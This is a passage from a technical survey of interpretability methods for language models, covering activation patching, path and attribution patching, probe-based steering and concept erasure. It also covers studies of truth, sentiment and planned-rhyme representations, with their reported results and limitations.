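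By then, the subject's last token already held a lot of information about the subject. Geva and colleagues converted its state into a ranking of vocabulary words and found that nearly half of the top 50 were related to the subject. This agrees with Meng's early site, and the knockout adds an estimate of when the information moves from that token to other positions.

Knockout blocks only the direct route from the subject to the last token. Information about the subject may already have reached the last token at lower layers, or it may travel through a token in between, so a weak effect does not show that the last token doesn't use that information. Blocking attention across nine layers also can't show which layer a transfer happens in. Blocking every route out of a position gives a cleaner result. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, researchers altered the states of one sentence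 at layer 6 and then blocked all later attention to that sentence from tokens outside it. The alteration then had exactly zero effect at the later positions they measured, as must happen if only attention carries information between tokens.

### Tracing a path through several heads

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream. If patching a head changes the answer, the head may act on the output directly or through other heads. Path patching separates these cases by sending the donor's activation only along chosen connections, while the other connections keep the recipient's values.

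Wang and colleagues introduced the method for the names task and worked backwards from the answer. They first patched only the direct paths from each head to the logits, using donor values from sentences with three unrelated names. This identified the name movers at the last token, along with two heads that reduced the model's preference for the correct answer. Next they patched only the paths into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. They found four earlier heads at the last token that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

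Continuing in this way, they assembled a circuit of 26 heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", heads at the second "John" detect the repetition. The four steering heads carry that signal to the last token, and the name movers then copy "Mary". Each step has a position and a layer, so the method shows where the steps happen and in what order. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalised the method into a formal way to state and test claims about which paths matter.

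### The order of steps in two-step questions

Researchers using these methods disagree about how models answer questions that require two facts in sequence. Biran and colleagues studied queries such as one asking for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They found the intermediate answer, John Lennon, at "Imagine" and the final answer at the last token. To test whether the intermediate answer moves to the last token, they used attention knockout in windows of seven layers and two decoding methods. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78–97% of the queries that the models answered correctly, mostly in the middle layers.

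The timing differed when the models failed. In Llama 3 8B, the transfer first appeared at layer 10.2 on average for correct answers and at layer 7.5 for wrong ones. For wrong answers, the intermediate answer on average became decodable only after the transfer, so information may have moved from "Imagine" to the last token too early. The two layer averages are not fully comparable, because Biran and colleagues used different criteria. For correct answers, they counted a knockout only if it stopped the model from giving the right answer, but for wrong ones they counted any change in the text, which is easier to trigger.

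Back-patching, which copies a later layer's state into an earlier layer, repaired 32–66% of the failed queries at "Imagine" and 36–62% at the last token, counting a query as repaired if any pair of layers worked. Some repairs at the last token may have passed along an answer the model had already found, since the decoding method recovered the right answer there in 33–65% of failed queries. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) addresses this problem in looped models, which run the same layers several times. It moves queries from a later loop into an earlier one and distinguishes retrieval that fits the intermediate answer from copying of the final answer.

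In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether models work through the steps in order. They applied the same decoding method to questions with two, three and four steps. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on questions it answered correctly. The middle columns show the average layer at which each answer first became decodable.

| Steps | First intermediate answer, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token | Questions where the final answer came first |
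|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

With four steps, the final answer tended to appear before the first intermediate one. With two steps, the answers appeared in the expected order on average, but not in more than a third of the individual questions. Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls likely answers from the whole context early on, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them.

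GPT-J showed no reversal on the same averages at any number of steps, so the reversal is less general than this table suggests. With four steps, GPT-J's first intermediate answer appeared at layer 5.4 and its final answer at layer 9.5. Decoding from early layers is also noisy, because the method can produce a common name by chance. Llama's four-step reversal remained when the team applied filters for this problem, though one filter reduced the gap to 0.2 layers.

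Liu and colleagues also measured causal effects by patching damaged states into intact runs. In GPT-J, early-layer states at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, especially for questions with more steps. In Llama 3 8B, they mattered much less than those at the subject. The early appearance of the final answer was most striking in Llama, which relied less on the states containing it, so its presence there is weak evidence that Llama skips the intermediate steps.

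The earlier interventions also leave open whether the model must find the intermediate answer before the final one. Liu and colleagues argue that knockout weakens the early recall of the final answer and back-patching strengthens it, which would explain both results without requiring that order. A more direct test would patch in a different intermediate answer and check whether the final answer changes to match. If replacing John Lennon with another performer made the model name that performer's spouse, the final answer would depend on the intermediate one, at least for that question.

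### The cost of a full map

Every cell of a patching map needs its own run of the model for every prompt pair. The small example above, with 13 positions, 32 layers and 200 pairs, takes 83,200 patched runs. With prompts of 1,000 tokens, it would take 6.4 million. Patching smaller components takes many more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

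Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. The gradient of $D$ with respect to a state gives the rate at which $D$ changes as each entry of that state changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the donor and recipient states predicts the effect of the patch:

$$D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{recipient}} \approx (h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial D}{\partial h}\Big|_{h = h_{\text{recipient}}}$$

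One run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients, are enough to give an estimate for every cell. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes extensions that score the connections between components in the same way.

The gradient estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which can be badly wrong for attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions and the first scores 6 higher than the second. The first position's weight is then 0.998, and small changes in the score barely affect it. If patching in the donor's activation lowers the score difference by 8, the estimated drop in weight is 0.02, but the weight actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and approximating only the computation that follows.

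The method can also miss a component whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, because a small error in either part can then make the estimated total far too small. To reduce such misses, the team repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all components by estimated effect and then actually patching the top ones, which removes false positives. Patching random subsets of the remaining components gives a statistical upper bound on the size of any effect the ranking missed. For a study of token positions, Heimersheim and Nanda's advice is to start with the residual stream and move to single heads or neurons only where it shows an effect, which further reduces the computation needed.

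## Intervening on the direction a probe has found

Patching a whole residual-stream state changes everything the model stores at that position and layer. If the answer changes, the cause could be the variable a probe found there or anything else that differs between the two runs. To test the probed variable alone, a researcher moves the state along the probe's direction and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

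### Patching, steering and erasing along one direction

Dividing a linear probe's weight vector by its own length gives a direction $w$ of length 1, and $h \cdot w$ measures how far a state $h$ lies along it. One-dimensional patching gives the recipient the donor's value of this number:

$$h' = h + \left((h_{\text{donor}} - h)\cdot w\right) w$$

Steering adds a fixed amount $\alpha$, which the experimenter chooses:

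$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Erasure gives every state the same value, usually that of the average state $\mu$, so that the probe can no longer tell the states apart:

$$h' = h - \left((h - \mu)\cdot w\right) w$$

Steering needs no donor run, which makes it convenient for testing whether a state holds a planned rhyme or an early decision. But it can push a state further along $w$ than any normal run would.

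Suppose states have only two entries and the probe's direction is $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The recipient state is (2, 1), the donor state is (9, 2), and the average state is halfway between them, at (5.5, 1.5). The direction $u = (0.8, -0.6)$ is perpendicular to $w$ and represents everything else in the state.

| Edit to the recipient | New state | Value along $w$ | Value along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
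| Full patch | (9, 2) | 7 | 6 |
| Patch along $w$ | (5, 5) | 7 | 1 |
| Steering with $\alpha = 10$ | (8, 9) | 12 | 1 |
| Erasure along $w$ | (3.5, 3) | 4.5 | 1 |

The full patch changes both values, while the patch along $w$ changes only the one the probe reads. Steering with $\alpha = 10$ overshoots the donor's value.

Erasure along $w$ may not hide the variable. It moves the donor state to (7.5, 0), which still differs from (3.5, 3) along $u$. If the two original states are the averages for the two values of the variable, a new probe can distinguish the values along $u$. Erasing along the line that joins the two averages would move both to the same point, (5.5, 1.5).

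### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether a model needs the properties that probes find. They worked with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides and whose states have 768 entries. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and trains another on what remains. This repeats until a new classifier does little better than always guessing the most common label.

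The team erased six grammatical properties from the final states, one at a time, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
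|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Linear probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer well above the baseline, but erasing the information they could read did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the effect of erasure, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude (the paper prints it as 8.5). Six properties are too few to establish how strong the relation is in general, and the erasures also differed enormously in size, but the result for phrase boundaries doesn't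 depend on that comparison.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop from 94% to 7% suggests, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 lowered accuracy nearly as much. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, its accuracy was 4.67% both after erasing grammatical relations and after removing random directions.

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at earlier layers. When a word was hidden from the model, erasing its coarse part of speech hurt the model's predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode it accurately only towards the last layers. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone would therefore have missed the effect around layer 3.

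### How erasure removes too much or too little

INLP often removes far more than the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with INLP and two methods that remove less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. For grammatical relations, it removed 41 directions, while INLP applied 779 successive projections. The table gives word accuracy after erasure, then after removing an equal amount at random.

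| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, so the damage from erasing those two is not evidence that BERT used them. With the other methods, erasure always did more damage than random removal. The effects were smaller than in the original study, but they support its conclusion that BERT uses these three properties.

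LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, exactly when every class has the same average state. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the states:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

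Here $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original state removes that part.

Even a precise method removes anything that correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence when the property is its grammatical function. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by erasing the property with INLP, then giving the model the correct labels as extra input and retraining its output layer. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other useful information. In the repeat study, accuracy recovered to 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE.

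Erasure can also leave usable information behind. Equal averages rule out a linear reading, but later layers are nonlinear and may still compute the variable, as they could from the two parity entries described earlier. *Erasing the Wrong Thing (2026)* adds that even when the averages are equal, a linear score can be informative by AUROC, which depends on ranking. Suppose a score is always 0 for one class, and for the other class is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but the score ranks the second class higher 90% of the time.

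The model may also recover the variable from somewhere else. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Attention can copy the information back from positions the experimenter left alone. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE at every layer in turn. If erasing a variable at one position and layer has no effect, the model may still depend on a copy elsewhere.

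### Truth at the end of a statement

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used patching to decide where to train their probes. They gave Llama 2 models two labelled examples, then a statement such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked whether it was true or false. In the donor prompt, "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", which made the statement true.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, patching the residual stream changed the answer at three groups of states. The first was at the city's name, the second was at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and the third was at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. Both prompts have the same tokens at the third group's positions, so the difference there had to come from what the model had computed about the statement. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes at the full stop, in the last layer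 of this group.

They compared logistic regression with a simpler probe whose direction runs from the average false statement to the average true one. They trained both probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to all the states in the end-of-statement group while the model judged statements about Spanish words. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model judged false statements to be true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. The "likely text" probes separated probable from improbable endings in text that made no factual claims.

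| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Difference in averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The different kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model their directions had very different effects. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to a weakness of logistic regression. If another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from that feature. This improves classification but moves the direction away from the one along which the model represents truth.

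The size of the edits probably also contributed. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that probe. In the two-dimensional example, this gives a step of length 5 along $w$, but 7.1 along the line between the averages. A direction tilted away from that line always gets a shorter step under this rule.

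Among the Spanish statements, true ones were nearly always more probable as text than false ones (correlation 0.95), and steering along a direction for probable text changed many answers. A large effect on these statements therefore does not show that a direction represents truth in particular.

Later work offers a possible explanation for why such directions form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. Knowing whether the text so far is true then helps to predict what follows, and the model learned to separate true from false statements linearly. Other studies described earlier show that the direction is less stable and less complete than the 2023 results suggested. Lampinen and colleagues found that a truth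 probe's scores could reverse on the topic being discussed in a conversation, and Tiwari and colleagues flipped only 18.1% of answers by removing a truth probe's whole direction.

### Sentiment stored at commas

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how models judge whether a text is positive or negative. They compared several ways of finding a direction for sentiment, including logistic regression and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, moves the output most towards the donor's. It therefore selects for causal effect rather than for how well a probe can read sentiment from the direction.

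They found the directions from short artificial film reviews and tested them by one-dimensional patching in Pythia-1.4B, an open model. On new artificial reviews, the DAS direction flipped every answer and the logistic direction flipped 86.4%. On real reviews, the DAS direction flipped 53.5%, the logistic direction 16.8% and a random direction 0.6%. These are the best results across layers, but choosing the best layer cannot explain gaps this large.

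The team also used the direction to test where the model kept the sentiment. They took real reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, and erased the sentiment direction at different tokens. Erasing it at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Erasing it only at the commas, which express no sentiment themselves, lowered accuracy to 82%, almost half as large a drop. Erasing random directions at every token lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Replacing the entire state at each comma with the average comma state lowered accuracy to 81%, hardly further than erasing only the direction there.

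In another test, the model read stories about two people, one who liked parties and one who hated them, and predicted how one of them would feel about a gala. The team patched in information from a story with the preferences reversed, keeping the attention weights fixed so that the model could not shift attention away from the patched tokens. Patching the phrases but not their commas lowered the logit difference by 38%, and patching only the commas lowered it by 37%.

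In versions that ended each preference with a full stop, the effect of the full stops relative to the phrases grew as more irrelevant text followed. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases with no irrelevant text, and 1.15 times with 22 irrelevant tokens after each preference. A researcher who patched only the emotional words could therefore underestimate how much sentiment reached the answer, especially in long prompts.

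Marks and Tegmark also found that models hold information about a statement's truth at punctuation tokens, but in their largest model this depended more on the context. Punctuation is a sensible place to look for information about a whole clause, though a new model or task still needs its own patching map.

### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Searching for the direction with the largest effect, unlike ordinary probing, risks finding one that works through a route the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a one-dimensional patch can produce the donor's answer this way.

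They illustrated this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results. The first value is disconnected, because it varies with the input but is multiplied by 0. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The output therefore comes entirely from the third value.

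Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, so their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the recipient along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant directions, changes its state to (3, 2, 1). The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as the donor's, even though the patch didn't change the third value. The disconnected values differ by 4 between the runs, and the patch added half of that difference to the dormant value.

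Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 small, using the names task. In that task, the output of the heads that steer the name movers indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. The team used DAS to find a direction for this signal in two places at the last token of the prompt: inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction. For the MLP, this is the part that its output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, they used the part that does not directly affect where the three name-mover heads attend.

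| What the patch replaced | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

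A loss of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name on average. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation did not reproduce the effect at all. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions can exist even when the layer has learned nothing about the task.

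The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact in one layer is poor evidence that the model stored it there. Makelov and colleagues found that the weight edits introduced by Meng and colleagues closely resemble one-dimensional interventions in layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the disconnected part of these interventions eliminated almost all of their effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that a model's states naturally vary in directions that the next component ignores, so a genuine representation will often have a disconnected part. They applied the test to the tiny network's third value, which does the copying. Removing its disconnected part left only 20% of the effect, so the output moved from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

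This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because Wu and colleagues patched along the remaining vector without first rescaling it to length 1, which the formula for one-dimensional patching requires. Rescaling it makes the output 5 again. But the combined direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then passes the test too, because the output depends on the hidden values only through the sum $2h_2 + h_3$, and every direction that affects the output has the same connected part. So although the tiny network illustrates how a dormant pathway can arise, we can't use it to tell whether this test detects one.

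Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. A large relative change in logits can leave the answer unchanged. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name falls by half, but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component often supplies only part of a signal, and that three such components together would change the answer.

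Makelov and colleagues also looked for dormant pathways in factual recall, fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues pointed out that such a direction may simply produce the donor's answer for that pair. This criticism does not apply to the names task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation, and Makelov and colleagues concede that there is no agreed standard for the true one. In the tiny network, rotating the coordinates makes the combined direction look like the genuine one. The two teams agree more closely on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, intervening on their direction in the residual stream at the last token flipped about 70% of answers, while intervening in the MLP flipped 4%. They found almost no signal at single earlier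 tokens.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model computes at a position passes through it. Signals from earlier components at that position therefore cannot bypass the patch, although attention can still bring in copies from other positions.

### Controls for an edit along one direction

The usual control is a random direction, but patching along one can change the state too little for a fair comparison. In a space of 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given vector is typically about 0.04. If the donor and recipient states are 10 units apart, a patch along a random direction moves the state by about 0.4 units, while a patch along the probe's direction might move it by 5. The probe's direction could then have a larger effect merely because its edit is larger. Steering along both directions with the same $\alpha$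 gives the added vectors the same norm, or length.

Comparing steps of equal norm can still be unfair if states vary much more along one direction than the other. A step of 5 may be ordinary along the probe's direction but far outside the normal range along a random one. The control directions should therefore also match the probe's direction in spread, meaning the standard deviation of the states' values along each direction. To find candidates, a researcher can subtract the average state from many saved states and add up the results with random weights, which favours directions in which states vary a lot. The researcher can then use the candidates whose spread is close to the probe's as controls.

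When steering has no effect, the experiment also needs to test a direction known to change the answer, using an edit of the same size at the same site. One option is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the state. Makelov and colleagues patched along a related gradient, that of the name movers' attention to each name, and flipped 45.1% of answers. If the known direction fails as well, the edit may be too small or the answer may not depend on that site.

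The edited states should also stay within the range the model normally produces. Checking only the value along $w$ can miss states outside that range. The patched state (5, 5) in the example above has values of 7 along $w$ and 1 along $u$, which each occur in normal states but may never occur together. Comparing the whole edited state with its nearest neighbours among normal states can reveal this.

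Later activations provide another check. In the names task, the MLP's output originally barely distinguished the two orders of names along the direction that the name movers read. After the MLP was patched, its output distinguished them strongly and in reverse. Such a change suggests that the edit has created a signal where the model normally has almost none.

### Steering along near-perfect probes in Pythia

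Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether accurate probes find directions that can steer a model. The study used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with eight checkpoints each from training step 1,000 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, Xun trained logistic probes on four families of tasks, then added each probe's direction to the state at the site where the probe read it. Xun measured how much this changed the right answer's logit relative to the strongest alternative, and compared the effect with that of adding random directions of the same norm at the same site.

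The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint onward. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the other five effects were negative, meaning that steering towards the right answer made it less likely, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive effect was in the 12B model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. At a threshold of two standard deviations, chance alone would produce about two apparent effects in 48 combinations.

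The effects were also tiny, at most 0.016 logits. A random direction typically had a larger effect in both the 6.9B model (0.029) and the 12B model (0.033), so neither of the two detectable effects in the 12B model is reliable.

Some of the null results are unsurprising because the larger models could barely do the tasks early in training, so there was little behaviour to steer. The AUROC of the 12B model's own answers rose from 0.524 at the first checkpoint to 0.909 at the last. The late checkpoints are therefore more informative, and steering had no detectable effect there either.

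A step of length 1 also shrank relative to the model's states during training. The typical size of the 12B model's states along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so the step was about 26 times the typical size at first and less than half of it at the end. The early negative effects may come from pushing states far outside their normal range. Xun reports that other edit strengths also had no effect wherever the standard one had none, which makes it less likely that the late edits were too weak.

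Xun's study tested only additive edits at a single site, chosen because the variable was readable there. Marks and Tegmark edited a group of states that patching had already shown to matter, and even there the logistic directions had little effect in the 13B model. Xun's results are good evidence that a near-perfect probe does not necessarily supply a steering direction. They do not show that the models made no use of the variable, because another direction, a full patch or an edit at several positions might have changed the answer.

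They also don't show where in a text information becomes usable. Xun concludes that information is readable before it is causal, but "before" here means earlier in training. To find a delay between token positions, a researcher would have to probe and steer the same trained model, with its weights fixed, at each position in the prompt.

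## Where models hold a planned rhyme: probing and patching compared

When a model writes a rhyming couplet, the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising, where the model writes the second line one token at a time and finds a rhyming word when it reaches the end, from planning, where it selects that word in advance. If models plan, the line-break token is a natural place to look for the rhyme, because the model processes it before writing any of the second line.

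### Candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence for planning comes from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, which *Planning or Improvisation?* describes in detail. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The team analysed the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reproduces the outputs of the model's MLPs from a large set of features (30 million here), few of which are active at a time. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

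The team then suppressed these two features and added one for "green", editing one token at a time. The final word changed only when they edited at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The rest of the line could change too. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing "rabbit" turned "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" into "His hunger was a powerful habit".

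Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because the model and the transcoder are proprietary. The test of different tokens also shows less than it seems to, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break and there was nothing to suppress anywhere else. The model might also have used the rhyme's sound at the last word of the first line when it wrote the second, and Maar and colleagues point out that the study did not analyse the activations there.

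### Reading the rhyme at each position and layer

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, put the question to 14 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They separate two claims about a position and layer:

- It contains a **planning-compatible representation** if a probe can predict the rhyming word that the model will write substantially better there than at other positions.
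- It is a **causally active planning site** if replacing its state with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

The first claim is about what is decodable, and the second is about which sites are sufficient to change the rhyme.

For the probes, Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets on varied subjects. They removed the second lines and had each model write its own, always taking the most probable token. At each position and layer, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that ended the model's line, then tested it on the other 200. They counted how often that word was among the probe's top five predictions and how often the prediction had the right rhyme according to a pronouncing dictionary.

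In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyme much more accurately from the last word of the first line and from the line break than from the tokens of the second line. Accuracy at the first line's last word peaked in early layers, as one would expect, because that word sets the rhyme.

As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,200 passages of general text to predict tokens further and further ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break, and the probes at the line break far outperformed those for general text.

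This control shows that the models' states do not usually reveal a token that far ahead, but not that a model has chosen its rhyming word by the line break. The first line has already fixed the sound, so a probe that can recover "fright" from the state at the line break can learn to guess "night". A classifier given only the last word of the first line would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from such guessing. Ma and Rui acknowledge that attention may have copied information about the rhyme to the line break without any later computation using it.

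The signal grew with model size. Ma and Rui measured the gap in accuracy between the line break and the first token of the second line, at the layer where the gap was largest. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the confidence interval included zero for every model up to 8 billion parameters but not for the largest in each family. They chose the layer using the same 200 couplets on which they measured the gap, which makes small gaps look more reliable than they are but can hardly account for a gap of 0.38.

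### Patching the last word and the line break

For patching, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts. The first lines in each pair differed only in their last word. One pair used "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The other pairs ended in doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. Both prompts in a pair then gave the same opening words for the second line, such as "and hoped that".

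They copied a state from the donor prompt into the other prompt, at either the last word or the line break. They then let the model finish the line and counted how often it rhymed with the donor's word. After a successful patch from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, the line became "and hoped that someone would appear". They sampled 20 completions per pair, or 100 for each combination of position and layer. The table gives the share of lines with the donor's rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

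| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models in which patching the line break produced the donor's rhyme more than 7% of the time. Probes could also read the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing the state there had almost no effect on what those models wrote. Both models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

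### The handoff near layer 30

Patching one layer at a time locates the change in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. Patches at the last word were highly effective in the early layers, then lost most of their effect around layer 30. Over the same layers, patches at the line break became effective, peaking at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the donor's rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%).

This crossover marks where the model copies the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Below layer 30, the line break does not yet hold this information, so patching the last word changes what the model later copies there. Above layer 30, the line break has its own copy, and the model mostly uses that copy when it writes the second line. Patching the line break leaves the original last word in place, which may be one reason the effect stays well below 100%.

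Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no crossover. Ma and Rui describe their last-word patches as effective at every layer. This cannot be literally true of the top layer, because later tokens cannot access it, but the contrast with Gemma-3-27B does not depend on that layer.

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that bring the rhyme to the line break. Patching single heads there in layers 27–45 had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. Two heads in layer 28 and one in layer 30 attended to that word with weights of 0.95 to 0.99. Patching the top three heads together had almost no effect, but patching the top five produced the donor's rhyme in 46% of lines.

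Path patching raised this to 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. It restricted the donor's influence to the route from the last word through these five heads to the line break. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did patching MLPs at the line break, so attention seems to move the rhyme information from the last word to the line break.

The 90% figure is imprecise. Five was the best-performing number of heads in the path-patching test. Sets of five to nine gave between 44% and 57%, and a set of fifteen gave only 32%. With so few prompt pairs, the interval for the share recovered also extends past 100%. The result is stronger evidence that a small group of heads accounts for most of the effect than that the group contains exactly five.

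### Controls and the limits of five prompt pairs

Ma and Rui checked that the patches were not merely disturbing the model. When they replaced the state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the donor's rhyme almost never appeared. With real patches on the "fright" and "fear" pair, it appeared in up to 96% of lines in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B. But they ran these two controls at the last word, not at the line break where the surprising result occurred.

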